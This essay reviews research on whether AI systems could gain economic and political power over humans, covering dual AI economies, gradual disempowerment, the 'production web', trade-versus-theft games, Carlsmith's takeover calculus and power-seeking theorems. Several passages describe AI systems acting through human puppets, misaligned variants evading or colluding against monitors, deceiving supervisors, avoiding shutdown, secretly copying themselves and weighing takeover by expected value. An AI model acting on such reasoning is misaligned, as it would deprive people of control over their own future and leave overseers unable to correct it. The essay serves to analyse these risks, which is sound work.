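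In the paper's first scenario with full automation, humans own everything and both fractions are zero for the world as a whole. Nearly all income eventually goes to the owners of chips and robots, because hardware is the slowest-growing input. That would make income about as unequal as ownership. The Gini coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0, where everyone has the same amount, to 1, where one person has everything. The paper cites US coefficients of 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and over 0.9 for publicly traded shares.

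The second scenario is a dual economy of humans and AI. AI systems gain control of the money they bring in, either because managers let them, perhaps under pressure to raise profits and win market share, or because the systems take control by force. The systems then buy capital of their own, and the two economies grow side by side. Growiec and colleagues expect the AI systems' share of the world's capital to approach 100%, even if the systems fully respect human property, because the human economy is nearly stagnant by comparison.

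The human share need not vanish if people can invest in the faster economy. Someone who held shares in AI-run companies and reinvested every dividend would grow richer as fast as the companies did. But people have to spend some of their returns on living, and an AI system that already has plenty of capital may have no reason to sell them shares. The two economies might even stop trading. *Artificial Superintelligence May be Useless* (Cai, Lu and colleagues, 2026) presents a very simple model with a fixed amount of money, in which there are equilibria where weaker agents buy nothing from much more powerful ones.

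At present, AI systems generally can't own property, because the law doesn't recognise them as persons. What an AI system earns belongs to the person or company that operates it. Growiec and colleagues mention several ways in which control could still pass to AI systems:

- Lawmakers could grant them legal personhood.
- A company could give its AI system the right to make decisions and agreements on its behalf.
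- An AI system could act through human "puppets", who would hold the property on paper and follow instructions.
- It could simply operate illegally.

*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) cites a proposal by Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein to give AI systems rights to make contracts and hold property.

A trade-only strategy rules out operating illegally or using a puppet to deceive a bank about who controls an account. Having the AI system act for a company would probably require the least new law. The shareholders would remain the owners, entitled to demand a dividend or replace the system. But if it invested much better than any human manager, they would lose money whenever they overruled it. The system could therefore end up directing a great deal of capital it didn't own, with the full consent of the shareholders it was making rich.

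### A smaller share of a larger economy

Humans can grow richer even as their share of the world's capital falls. Suppose humans own 100 units of capital, which grow by 3% a year after they pay for what they consume, and AI systems own 1 unit, which grows by 20% a year.

| | At the start | After 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| Human capital | 100 | 438 |
| AI capital | 1 | 9,100 |
| Human share | 99% | 4.6% |

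Humans are more than four times richer, but their share of total wealth has fallen from nearly all to less than a twentieth. If they only want things that AI can produce in any quantity, such as medicines and films, the smaller share matters little. But if the price of land rose in proportion to total wealth, which has grown 94-fold, people who sold all their other assets to buy land could afford less than a twentieth as much of it as before.

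In Mohseni's model, people are as well off as before AI if they keep a fraction 1/s of the world's resources, where s is how many times more productive AI has made the resources people hold. If s is 10, a tenth is enough. A share of 4.6% would be enough only if people could get about 22 times as much out of each unit of resources. That seems plausible for computing but very hard for farmland, at least with anything like today's farming. If the human share keeps falling towards zero, s has to keep rising just to stop people from becoming worse off than they were before AI.

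### Living on capital

Barnett thinks wages will probably fall below subsistence eventually, but he is optimistic about how people will live. In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) predict that full automation will make wages collapse but leave most people vastly better off, because people will live on investments, rents and government payments. They compare the change to the end of child labour, which families gave up once machines had made them rich enough to do without their children's wages. The essay appeared on the website of Mechanize, a company that wants to automate all work as soon as possible, so they have an interest in the conclusion.

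Barnett and colleagues use Qatar as their model for the future. Migrants make up about 94% of its workforce, but only citizens can receive most welfare benefits, which include a minimum pension worth over $5,700 a month and early retirement at 50. They suggest that humanity could live off trillions of digital workers in the same way. They call a tenfold rise in GDP a very conservative estimate, and calculate that if US tax revenue rose in proportion, the government could lower the retirement age to 18 and pay every adult over $150,000 a year.

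People can live off capital only if they own some before their wages collapse. Barnett and colleagues argue that even small holdings would be enough in a much richer world, but accept that people with almost no capital might starve. A family with $20,000 in shares would have $200,000 if its savings grew tenfold along with the economy. At a 5% return, that would pay $10,000 a year, which would not fund a comfortable retirement if rents had also risen. Returns could be far higher in a fast-growing economy, but many families own no shares.

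Everyone else would depend on public payments. Brookings' *Preparing for the non-existent future of work* says that avoiding mass misery after a large fall in wages would require either widely distributed ownership of capital or government benefits. Barnett and colleagues expect governments to provide the benefits, because social spending has grown as countries have become richer and now takes 15 to 35% of GDP in developed countries. They reject the objection that the rich would block this spending, arguing that the rich would already have abolished progressive income tax if they could.

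Growiec and colleagues are less sure that governments could collect the money. Capital moves across borders much more easily than workers do, so owners could shift it to tax havens unless countries cooperated. A country without its own AI industry would have even less to tax. Its citizens could lose their wages to AI systems whose profits went abroad, where an arrangement like Qatar's would benefit other people.

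A fixed payment would soon become irrelevant in a fast-growing economy, so Growiec and colleagues suggest tying a basic income to total output or to the amount of capital. Another option is universal basic capital, which gives everyone a stake that pays a share of capital income and rises as capital grows. They add that people must not be able to sell their stakes, or ownership would become concentrated again. Such a stake would also protect people from being outbid for land and energy better than a pension indexed only to the price of manufactured goods.

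Qatari citizens can rely on their pensions because the state favours citizens over the migrants who do most of the work. Humans would need their governments to keep favouring them in the same way after humans had lost whatever political influence comes from being needed as workers.

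## Could the world be reshaped without anyone aiming at it?

Qatar's government looks after citizens whose labour it hardly needs, but other governments might not. Mohseni cites a study of oil and democracy by the political scientist Michael Ross for the claim that states tend to be less accountable to their citizens when they depend little on taxing them. In 2025 Jan Kulveit and coauthors used a similar idea to make a much broader argument, which they called "gradual disempowerment". They hold that states, economies and cultures have served people fairly well partly because they needed human work and thinking. If AI takes over both, that reason disappears, and people could permanently lose control of their civilisation, even if AI improves slowly and no AI system tries to gain power.

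### How each change weakens the next check

In a hypothetical country where every decision is legal and has a sensible motive, an insurance company replaces its claims staff with AI because a rival has already done so and cut its prices. The staff can no longer put pressure on the company by going on strike. Other companies follow, total wages fall, and the government starts to collect most of its revenue from a handful of AI companies. The finance minister now has a strong reason to ask those companies what they want and less reason to worry about angry taxpayers.

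The army then buys drones. A government would justify this by saying that drones cost less and save soldiers' lives (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025, *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*). But drones also free it from worrying that soldiers will refuse an order to fire on a crowd. Meanwhile people get their news, advice and some of their companionship from AI products that the large taxpaying companies sell.

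Nobody in this country set out to weaken the public. But workers who could still strike might have demanded a share of the profits, and a government that still needed their taxes might have listened. Kulveit and coauthors put the most emphasis on how economic power and political influence reinforce each other. Companies that profit from replacing people can spend the money on influencing laws and public opinion, and friendlier laws then let them replace more people. A company or country that refuses to replace people falls behind those that do.

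The argument is weakest on voting. Pensioners in rich democracies mostly don't work or serve in the army, yet governments treat them well because they vote. So the argument holds only if votes lose their force too. That could happen if AI products shaped what people wanted, or if officials relied so heavily on AI that elections changed little, but neither follows from the loss of jobs alone.

### An economy that can do without people

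Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, reached a similar conclusion by thinking about trade. They begin with AI systems gradually replacing workers until machines do most of the buying and selling. They call this future bleak for many people but not yet a threat to human survival.

Automated companies could become a threat once they no longer need to trade with people. Idealistic people might set up autonomous corporations to make finance or manufacturing more efficient or transparent, and these could later move into mining, oil drilling and forestry. Suppose an automated mine sells ore to an automated smelter, which sells metal to a robot factory, which sells robots to the mine. If some combination of these companies can maintain and expand itself without people, a human boycott has no effect on it, and humanity has lost what Critch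 and Krueger call its trade leverage. No one person or institution decided to create this economy, so no one in particular was responsible for checking whether it was safe. Critch and Krueger present this as a possibility to guard against, not as a forecast.

Critch told a fuller version in 2021, in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. Companies buy software that helps managers make decisions, and managers find that it can do nearly all of their job. Companies that don't automate start to lose business. The most automated ones, in materials, property, construction and utilities, increasingly trade with one another, and Critch calls the resulting network the "production web". These companies replace their human workers with software and robots, give the workers very generous retirement packages, and sell the public plenty of goods at very low prices.

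The low prices make the web hard to regulate. Antitrust action in the story depends on whether consumers are worse off, and they aren't. Board members can no longer tell whether their companies serve people or merely appease them. In one version, countries with loose rules attract the automated companies and boom, so stricter countries relax their rules or decline. When some people ask for a shutdown, governments find they would have to fight a civil war against the companies and everyone who depends on them.

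Critch tells the story twice, once with managers automated first and once with engineers automated first, and it ends the same way both times. He compares this to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person gets distracted, the others keep going and she catches up, and it hardly matters who is in front. He argues that competitive pressure to produce works like this, so correcting one company or one AI system would not change where the economy is heading.

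But a company in the web can automate as fully and trade as quickly as its rivals while its AI managers do exactly what its shareholders would want if they understood everything. It's not obvious when competition would make such a company act against those shareholders. The clearest cases are where protecting people costs money, such as cleaning up waste water, and governments already deal with these by making every company pay. To explain the rest of the harm, Critch also assumes that the companies' objectives are opaque networks of parameters, tuned to produce profitable behaviour, and that these objectives turn out not to match human well-being. His scenario therefore doesn't require AI systems to be ambitious, but it does require their owners to have misunderstood their goals.

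The story also departs from a trade-only strategy near the end, when the companies' facilities are "well-defended". A company that fights a lawful order to close no longer relies on lawful exchange. In a purely lawful version, people would have to leave the web running because they could not eat or heat their homes without it. This seems possible, since few governments could close their banks or power stations today, but only if the public had let every alternative disappear.

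### Fields, water and air

People need food, clean water and a narrow range of temperatures, which machines don't need in the same form. Critch and Krueger therefore expect a self-sufficient machine economy to be dangerous by default, because of the resources it would use and the waste it would release. The leading companies would have to coordinate to provide something like welfare payments and environmental protection for people who had nothing to sell to those companies.

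Critch and Tsimerman describe how this could kill nearly everyone. In their story, robots win legal rights because many people see them as friends, and in 2030 they join the workforce as legal persons. They become the main producers and consumers, and outnumber human voters. Solar panels then earn more than crops on the same land, so owners convert their fields and the food supply shrinks. In some regions, pollution rises to levels toxic to people but harmless to machines. Most of the remaining humans starve within a few years.

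The story's dates are hard to take seriously, and it gives robots the vote, which removes the one protection people would otherwise have kept. Its machines also kill humans who try to regain control by force. But nobody in the story wants humanity to die, and landowners can convert fields for profit without breaking any law.

The land problem is further off than the story suggests. A hectare of solar panels generates very roughly 700 megawatt-hours a year, so about 45 million hectares of panels, an area equal to 3% of the world's cropland, could supply all the electricity the world uses today. Panels covering an area equal to all cropland would generate more than 30 times as much, and many of them could be built in deserts. AI's power use would have to double about 13 times to need that much area, starting from the roughly 14 gigawatts that the world's AI chips could draw now.

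Hunger could start much sooner, though, since the poorest people could be outbid for food. Critch's story also lists drinking water and atmospheric oxygen among the things machines might use up. Local water shortages are plausible, because industry can drain or poison a river basin within years. The atmosphere holds so much oxygen that running out of it is much less plausible.

### When the fastest growers inherit the economy

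All these scenarios depend on somebody continuing to expand. AI systems with satiable aims would stop, but a very small exception is enough for expansion to continue, so the scenarios require little ambition.

Suppose 100 companies run by AI start with equal capital and all earn 20% a year on it. Ninety-nine of them pay most of their profit to shareholders and grow by 3% a year. One reinvests everything and grows by 20%. This company goes from 1% of the group's capital to half in about 30 years, by the same compounding that would take an AI sector from 1% of the economy to half. The group's growth rate rises from 3.2% to 11.5% over those 30 years and keeps rising afterward. Someone who looked only at the totals might conclude that the AI systems had become greedier, although no company has changed its policy.

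The one company might reinvest because its AI system aims for growth, because its owner told it to, or because a founder who has since died wrote the rule into its charter. It would grow at the same rate in each case. So selection doesn't quite remove the need for ambition, but the ambition can come from almost anywhere. Even if engineers managed to remove it from every AI system, one ambitious owner in a hundred could be enough.

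Human fortunes can compound in the same way, but they rarely take over an economy because owners die and divide their wealth among heirs, the heirs spend it, and large companies run out of good investments. An AI-run company has no heirs, but it might still struggle to earn 20% once it made up half of the economy. Other companies' shareholders could also use their dividends to buy shares in the AI-run company, which would speed up its growth but spread its ownership. A government could also tax retained profits heavily enough that the company grew no faster than the others.

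Mohseni applies the same reasoning to how AI systems treat people. Suppose "aligned" variants leave some share of their resources to humans, misaligned variants leave nothing, and each kind grows in proportion to what it keeps. Monitors catch a misaligned variant with probability q and take a fraction σ of its resources. Misaligned variants then spread if

σ × q < the share that aligned variants leave to humans

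Misaligned variants spread if their expected penalty is smaller than what the aligned variants give up. A penalty here means any loss, including developers retiring a model or customers leaving it.

Suppose aligned variants give people 10% of what they earn, while monitors catch 15% of the misaligned variants each year and take half the income of each one caught. The expected penalty is 7.5% of income, less than the 10% the aligned variants give up, so the misaligned variants spread. If monitors caught 40% instead, the expected penalty would be 20%, and the misaligned variants would die out.

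Monitoring is less effective if the monitors are AI systems from the same population, because the misaligned ones don't report each other. Monitors that catch 40% when all are honest catch only 20% when half are misaligned. The expected penalty is then exactly 10%, which makes half the tipping point in this example. Misaligned variants die out if they start below half the population and take over if they start above it.

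Mohseni's condition determines which variants win but not how long they take. Suppose capital earns 20% a year and both kinds reinvest all they keep. In the example with the 7.5% penalty, the aligned variants then grow by 18% a year and the misaligned ones by 18.5%. The misaligned variants would need more than 1,000 years to go from 1% of the capital to half. Even with no penalty, they would need about 270 years. Selection through reinvested profits is therefore slow unless aligned variants are very generous.

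The change could be much faster if people copy whichever AI systems earn the most. A company can replace every AI system it uses with a more profitable one in an afternoon, and its competitors can do the same a week later. Mohseni simulates different speeds of selection along an imagined path from AI that depends on people to AI that doesn't. People become worse off on average than before AI about three-quarters of the way along the path if the mix of AI variants stays fixed, but less than a third of the way along if selection is fast. He chose the parameters behind these numbers for illustration, but the importance of speed doesn't depend on them.

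Developers also choose which variants to copy, and they can select for good behaviour. Mohseni, citing Boudry and Friederich's 2025 paper on natural selection and AI, notes that this is more like domestication than natural selection. Breeders made dogs tame by keeping the tame ones. But breeders can see which dogs bite, while Mohseni expects misaligned AI variants to become harder to detect as they become more capable.

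Goodwill among AI systems may not be enough either. When one AI supports people, every other AI that cares about them benefits without contributing. The systems that care most therefore end up providing the support, and they grow more slowly as a result. In Mohseni's model, if even one AI with some resources cares too little, the human share eventually falls until people are no better off than before AI, or are worse off. He takes this as evidence against a suggestion by Cappelen and colleagues that a single well-aligned AI might be enough. A compulsory tax on every system would avoid the problem, but only if systems that evade it are caught.

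### Could owners and voters stop it?

The most detailed published reply to Kulveit and coauthors is *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, which its author describes as rough notes. It accepts that people will stop earning wages but denies that they will therefore lose economic power. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. If AI systems do earn wages, companies can cheaply make more of them, which may push their wages down to the cost of running them. If their wages still stay high, people can tax them at more than 50%.

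Competition doesn't obviously push owners to give their property away, either. An investor who wants to keep up with her rivals can let an AI system manage her money without supervision and still own it. Similarly, AI systems may make most films and songs, but if people have most of the money, producers will still make what people want to buy.

The reply also relies on good advice from AI. A few countries and companies lead in AI, so perhaps a few dozen people control the most important decisions. If their AI systems are truthful, these people will learn that they are about to lose control, and they will have strong reason to agree on a way to prevent it. They will deal with each other repeatedly, which makes such agreements easier to keep. Because the process is gradual, they can watch it happen and respond with better AI than anyone has now.

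This is a strong reply to the claim that all humans would lose control, but it is much weaker as reassurance for most people, as *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* acknowledges. The paper expects a severe concentration of power, in which a small elite of owners and officials lets markets and politics disempower everyone else without necessarily planning to. People who lost any say over their future would gain little from the elite keeping theirs. If AI systems reliably do what their users want, the paper considers the disempowerment of all humans about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

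The advice may also fail to reach the people who need it. Most AI systems will probably work for companies and government departments rather than for individual citizens. A system that faithfully serves a ministry will help it do its job, even if that job includes keeping citizens out of its decisions. Even if a citizen learned from her own truthful assistant that only a sweeping reform of the government would help, she would still need millions of others to act with her.

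People can also understand a danger and still fail to coordinate against it. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives the example of Native American leaders who knew that Europeans threatened their independence. A leader who was losing a civil war would offer the British a foothold in return for military help, and his opponent then had to make a deal with the French. Alexander imagines the United States and China each bringing a few AI systems into key areas to get ahead of the other, and putting off their doubts about the systems until later.

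*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* also tries to make the best case for the view it criticises, and its author found the result more convincing than expected. In its scenario, about 20 leading AI companies compete across several power blocs, and systems that partly follow their own preferences are more profitable. People who use these systems come to believe that this is fine, because people like an ideology that justifies what they already do. They also prefer AI systems that play down the risks. People who want the truth can still buy it, but they start fewer AI companies and own less of the economy each year. Selection here acts on human owners as well as on AI systems.

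Owners and voters could interrupt this by changing the rules, and early on that might be easy. A tax on retained profits, a ban on AI systems holding property, or a guaranteed human stake in AI companies would each slow the accumulation. But people might not be certain enough to act before reversing course became too difficult. In Critch's story, they become certain only after everyone has come to depend on the automated companies for food.

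### Is a lawful handover bad?

Barnett expects human wages eventually to fall below subsistence, but he thinks a gradual and peaceful handover to AI need not be a catastrophe and could even be good. He compares it to the decline of the aristocracy during the Industrial Revolution. Aristocrats lost influence as a class, but the economy was growing, so many of them did not become poorer, and most other people gained. Humans could likewise keep their land, shares and pensions and live well while AI systems ran most of the world.

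He also denies that human interests are the only ones that matter. If AI systems have experiences and goals of their own, he sees no good reason to treat the difference between biological and silicon minds as morally decisive. People let their children grow up and pursue their own aims within the law, and he would take the same attitude to AI. Someone could accept this and still think the handover would be a disaster for humans.

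*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* defends handing decisions to AI for a different reason. It argues that people are often selfish and incompetent, and that AI systems that truly served them might choose better and so give them more control over what happens. It compares keeping humans in charge once such systems exist to letting a ten-year-old make big decisions. This argument applies only to AI systems that work for people, whereas Barnett is also willing to hand power to systems with their own aims.

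Barnett is right that wealth isn't zero-sum. The capital people own can quadruple while its share of the total collapses. But control over a particular decision is much closer to zero-sum. If people want to farm a valley and AI companies want to flood it for a reservoir, only one side can get its way, however rich both are. Mohseni grants that people who care only about what they consume may be cheap to satisfy, but argues that many people also value being able to correct AI systems when they go wrong. Those people could lose something important to them even if they receive a generous pension.

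The aristocrats also had an advantage that humans would lack, because their children could become bankers, engineers or members of parliament and so join the class that had replaced them. They also lived under laws that the new rulers wanted for themselves. Barnett answers that everyone already depends on the law for protection from those who are stronger, since any one person is far weaker than the rest of society combined and yet doesn't live in fear. But the rest of society is made up of people who are also weak individually, so nearly all of them benefit from laws that protect the weak.

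AI systems might have a similar motive if there were many of them with different aims. Alexander points out that minorities support one another's rights partly because each fears being next. In his most hopeful version of a world with imperfectly aligned AI, the systems become much richer than humans but pursue their goals legally. Humans end up like Native Americans in the United States today, poor and with little influence but protected by the same laws as everyone else. Daniel Kokotajlo, then a researcher at OpenAI, told Alexander he gave something like this about a 5% chance of working. One reason for doubt is that copies of the same model would probably share the same values, so there might be only a few factions, and these could make treaties with one another and leave humans out.

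## When does trade pay an AI better than force?

In the scenario so far, the AI systems stick to trade by assumption. An AI system that wanted resources and didn't care about people would stick to trade only as long as theft, fraud or violence would get it less. Barnett, who sees little wrong with a lawful handover to AI, also thinks most AI systems would have no good reason to attempt an unlawful one.

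### Getting rich within the law

Barnett made this argument in 2024, before he co-founded the automation company Mechanize, and he now has a commercial interest in it. He imagines someone hiring an AI system whose only goal is to have more paperclips. It spends its wage on paperclips. The AI and its employer both gain without sharing values, just as restaurant customers and cooks usually do. An AI system that is far more skilled than people can charge more for its work, so greater ability improves its lawful options as well as its chances in a fight.

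In a comment on *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (Carlsmith 2024), Barnett stressed that taking over the world by violence has drawbacks. A plot can fail, or someone can discover it before it starts, and each extra ally makes discovery more likely. A war also destroys things the winner wanted.

Barnett expects other AI systems to defend property for selfish reasons. They would need predictable laws to make long-term plans. They would also become obsolete as better models arrived, so they would have reason to fear a precedent for robbing the obsolete. He compares humans in such a world to pensioners and small countries today, whose wealth stronger parties could take but mostly leave alone.

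One objection is that an AI system that could get away with stealing would keep everything it took while barely weakening the norm against theft. Barnett answers that ordinary law deals with lone thieves, but robbing all humans would take a joint decision by AI systems, which would have to consider the precedent.

But AI systems could set a narrower precedent. They would have all the security they wanted under a rule that protected every AI system, however old, but no humans. Colonial governments, for example, enforced property law among settlers while taking land from the people who already lived there. Fear of precedent protects humans only if AI systems can't easily exclude them from the rule, perhaps because human and AI companies owe each other so much that robbing one group would ruin the other.

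### How likely does punishment have to be?

Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, models the choice between trade and theft as a game. The AI system in the game gives no weight to human welfare. Its goal is to make paperclips, which requires zinc that humans own. The AI moves first and either buys the zinc or steals it. If it steals, humans can either do nothing or pay to recover the zinc and punish the AI, for example by fining it, capping its electricity or cutting off its internet access.

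The AI does best if it steals and humans do nothing, next best if it trades, and worst if it is punished. After a theft, humans compare what they would lose by doing nothing with what they would lose by punishing the AI. If they would lose less by punishing it, their threat is credible, so the AI trades. If they would lose more, the AI steals, because it knows they won't punish it. Thompson accepts that people might sensibly tolerate some theft by AI, as societies tolerate some crime when stopping all of it would cost too much.

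In this game the AI knows beforehand whether humans will punish it. In practice it would have to guess. As an illustration, with numbers that are not Thompson's, suppose that successful theft is worth 10 to the AI, trade is worth 4 and punishment is worth −6. If the chance of punishment is p, theft is worth on average

10(1 − p) − 6p = 10 − 16p

That is more than 4 only if p is below 6/16, or 37.5%. Changing one number at a time moves the threshold a long way:

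| | Theft | Trade | Punishment | Theft pays if the chance of punishment is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 10 | 4 | −6 | 37.5% |
| Trade pays more | 10 | 8 | −6 | 12.5% |
| Harsher punishment | 10 | 4 | −30 | 15% |
| Larger haul | 100 | 4 | −6 | 91% |

Doubling what the AI earns by trade deters theft slightly better than making the punishment five times as harsh, which supports Barnett's point about wages. But deterrence gets harder as the amount the AI could steal grows. Humans may be able to deter an AI system from emptying a warehouse, but to deter it from seizing a country's power grid, they would have to be almost certain to catch it. If it seized control of everything, nobody would be left to punish it.

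### When nobody can punish the AI

Thompson then supposes that the AI is too strong for any government to punish, and finds three situations in which it still wouldn't take everything.

One possibility is that several equally strong AI systems each control a territory. People who lose everything in one territory can move their production to another. The local AI might then do better by "skimming", which means taking some zinc every year but leaving enough that people stay. Let S be what it gets in the year it takes everything, s what it gets in each later year, and T what it gets each year by skimming. It skims if

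δ(S − s) ≥ S − T

Here δ measures the AI's patience, as the value it places on a payoff next year relative to the same payoff now. If S is 10, T is 6 and s is 2, the AI skims as long as δ is at least 0.5. This incentive to skim protects people only if the AI wants what they will make in future, if its rivals don't collude with it, and if people can take their production with them when they move to another territory, which miners, for example, can't do.

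If people have nowhere to go, a single dominant AI may tax them instead. Thompson borrows this idea from the economist Mancur Olson, who argued that a ruler with a lasting stake in a country's output takes less than a passing bandit would. People who expect to lose everything stop producing a surplus, so a patient ruler leaves them enough to make work worthwhile. The same inequality applies. Thompson expects AI systems to be patient because they can have backups and no natural lifespan. Barnett's remark about obsolescence suggests the opposite, since a model that expects a successor to replace it within a year has little reason to protect next year's zinc supply.

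The taxing AI also has to want human output. Thompson explains this by comparative advantage, so the argument depends on computing staying scarce, as Smith's argument about wages does. The protection is also grim, since the model, as Thompson acknowledges, would equally describe a slave-owner who provides food, healthcare and education because they raise output. Neither the skimming AI nor the taxing AI trades, because both always get more by taking some of the zinc than by paying for it.

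The AI does trade in Thompson's last situation, where it has only one chance to steal and so no interest in people's future output. It would take any surplus people made, so they make only what they need to live on. An AI that wants more zinc then has to pay in advance. It does so if the zinc, discounted for the wait, is worth at least as much to it as its best alternative. If the zinc is worth 4 and ignoring people is worth 3, the AI trades only if it values a payoff after the wait at 75% or more of the same payoff now. Thompson adapted this from the economist Peter Leeson's work on how people in late precolonial west central Africa traded with bandits.

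If an AI seized any surplus people produced, they would have little reason to produce one, even without an organised strike. This gives the AI a reason to trade only if it wants goods that don't exist yet and can't force people to make them. It doesn't protect goods that already exist. Even if people refused to refine more zinc, a strong enough AI could still take their land, ore and power stations.

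Thompson concludes that the worst outcome requires that humans can't punish the AI, that they can't escape it, and that it is impatient. But his three weaker positions all assume that the AI wants something people produce, so they offer less protection as AI systems come to need people less. He suggests that a self-sufficient AI would have little reason to steal, and that humans might pay it to pollute less. That works for an AI that doesn't want anything people own, but an AI that wanted farmland for solar panels could have a strong reason to take it from people whose work it didn't need.

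### The best peaceful alternative

Thompson's AI always wants more zinc, but an AI system with a satiable aim might have little to gain from stealing. Carlsmith offers a more general way to compare an AI's best plan for taking over the world with its best peaceful plan. The comparison depends on five things:

- how satisfied the AI would be with its best peaceful plan
- how much it would value the world it controlled after a successful takeover
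- how much it would dislike what it had to do on the way, such as lying or killing
- how likely it thinks the takeover is to succeed
- how bad a failed attempt would be by its own standards

Comparing trade with force only matters if the AI can make a plan and stick to it. The AI must also care about outcomes in the world over a period long enough to take over and then use the power. An AI that must fetch coffee within five minutes gains nothing from a takeover that would take a year to complete.

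Carlsmith treats the choice as roughly a calculation of expected value. In simplified form, the AI attempts a takeover if

p × W + (1 − p) × F > B

where p is its chance of success, W is the value of succeeding, F is the value of failing and B is the value of the best peaceful plan. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that W is 100 and F is 0. An AI system that only wants to keep traffic moving in one city might already get 95 out of 100 peacefully, so it would need a chance of success above 95%. One that wanted as many paperclips as possible might get 20 peacefully, and it would need only 20%. If both disliked lying and violence enough to take 10 off the value of winning, the paperclip system would need a chance of just over 22%, and the traffic system would never try.

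A lack of ambition therefore helps a great deal when takeover is difficult, but much less when takeover is nearly certain to succeed. With a 99% chance of success, the traffic system would attempt takeover too, unless it had scruples. Carlsmith recalls Bostrom's example of an AI that has to make at least one paperclip, and takes over the world to check and recheck that it has done so. This makes sense only if the AI gives up and risks almost nothing by taking over.

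Carlsmith finds that the classic case for AI takeover relies heavily on assuming that AI will be capable enough to take over very easily, by many different routes. With enough routes, it could also find one that its scruples don't rule out. For example, an AI trained not to lie might find a way to mislead people that didn't fit its own idea of lying.

The choice is harder for weaker systems, which may have only a few ways to get what they want, all involving something they dislike. The method can also affect how much the outcome is worth. Someone might happily accept a peaceful, flourishing kingdom but have no use for one they had to destroy with nuclear weapons. An AI that needs allies with different goals also has to share the winnings, which Carlsmith says the classic arguments have mostly neglected.

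An AI that can earn and spend money can buy what it wants even if nobody else wants the same things. This seems to answer a pessimist who objects that an AI whose values nobody shares would get almost nothing from its best peaceful plan. But as long as the law doesn't let AI systems own property, an AI with its own aims has few lawful ways to pursue them, so Barnett's argument would be much stronger if that law changed.

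Carlsmith's comparison also applies to smaller offences, such as an AI deceiving its supervisor, avoiding shutdown or secretly copying itself to another computer. These are probably the more pressing cases for human-level systems, because an AI could hide some income from its owner much more easily than it could conquer a country, and would lose much less if it failed.

### Ants, furs and nutmeg

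People who doubt that a far more capable AI would trade with humans often say that humans don't trade with ants. In her 2023 essay *We Don't Trade with Ants*, Grace points out that ants could do plenty of useful work, such as cleaning pipes, chasing other insects off crops and mending things in places too small for human hands. People can't get this work by force, because killing the ants only removes the workers. She thinks the main obstacle to trade is that people and ants can't communicate. AI systems can talk to people, so that obstacle wouldn't apply.

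Grace is right about labour, but ants also occupy land. A builder who wants the site of a nest destroys the nest. Even if the ants could talk, their work might be worth less to him than the site. But he might be able to pay talking ants to leave, which would be cheaper than fighting them if they were strong enough to do damage.

European conquest is a harder case for the optimists, because the two sides could talk and often did trade. Fur traders in North America depended for generations on Indigenous trappers and mostly paid them. Settlers, by contrast, wanted farmland, and the people living on it were in their way. Thompson cites *Raid or Trade?*, a 1994 paper by the economists Terry Anderson and Fred McChesney, among studies of cooperation without a common government, but the paper also helps explain why the cooperation broke down. Settlers were more willing to negotiate for land when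 they had to do the fighting themselves, and a standing army shifted much of the burden of war onto others.

The Banda Islands, in what is now Indonesia, are a worse precedent. The Dutch East India Company had bought nutmeg there for years, but it wanted a monopoly and the islanders kept selling to others, so in 1621 it conquered the islands. Its forces killed, enslaved or drove out most of a population often put at around 15,000, and the company brought in enslaved workers to tend the trees. Like Thompson's taxing ruler, the company had a long-term interest in the islands' output, but this didn't protect the islanders because other people could be forced to do their work.

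Barnett's argument is about parties that share a legal system, but the company and the islanders didn't share one. AI systems would start out with human customers, under human laws, so they would be less likely than the company to start with conquest. But law restrained Dutch merchants at home in the same years, and they didn't extend its protection to Banda.

### Do the theorems show that AI would seize power?

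In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) try to prove mathematically that agents with many different goals would take resources. Their model divides the universe into regions. An agent cares about what happens in some regions, and can use resources from one region in another. They prove that if the agent is indifferent to a region, can get more resources out of it than it puts in, and can use the extra resources to do better elsewhere, then every optimal strategy takes resources from that region.

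Their example is a universe of bits, each of which is 1, 0 or burnt out. The agent gains a unit of energy by burning a bit, and spends a unit to turn a 0 into a 1. It wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about. If it doesn't care about the region where humans live, it burns every bit there, or all but one, as long as there are enough 0s elsewhere to spend the energy on. If it does care about that region, it fills it with 1s and burns nearly all the rest, whatever arrangement the inhabitants would have preferred.

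In Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model, the agent trades as long as trade gains it more than force would. They think this is a reasonable assumption only if the agent isn't much more powerful than humanity as a whole. Their disagreement with Barnett is therefore mostly about how much the agent would lose by using force. The model is little help in estimating that, because it has no police or rival AI systems unless someone builds them into a region. It also assumes that the agent can find the best possible plan, which they admit no real system could do.

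Under the model, an AI could use energy from both Earth and space, which is a reply to people who expect it to leave Earth alone because space has so much more. A square metre of land receives about 10 million joules of sunlight a day, nearly 3 kilowatt-hours, and an AI would leave this alone only if the energy wasn't worth the resources needed to collect it.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that superintelligent AI would kill everyone, made a similar point in a 2024 essay about sunlight. Earth receives about 4.5 parts in 10 billion of the Sun's output. The same fraction of the French billionaire Bernard Arnault's fortune, which Yudkowsky put at $170 billion, is about $77. Yudkowsky argues that an AI collecting the Sun's light wouldn't let Earth's share through just because it was small, as Arnault wouldn't give a stranger $77 just because he could easily afford it.

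The comparison shows that great wealth doesn't make anyone generous. But Arnault doesn't rob strangers of $77 either, and the question is whether an AI would take what people already have. If sparing people required less than a billionth of an AI's resources, a slight concern for them might be enough. Yudkowsky's example is most convincing for an AI that has no such concern and that nobody can resist, and human-level systems are far from being able to enclose the Sun.

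David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, doubts that these theorems add much to the case for danger. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), he accepts that an agent indifferent to humanity would treat it badly, but finds this unsurprising. He compares it to his own indifference to coffee beans, which he grinds up every morning. The universe of bits model assumes how much the agent cares about each region. If the agent's designers made it care most about the human region, the same mathematics implies that it would take resources from elsewhere to use there.

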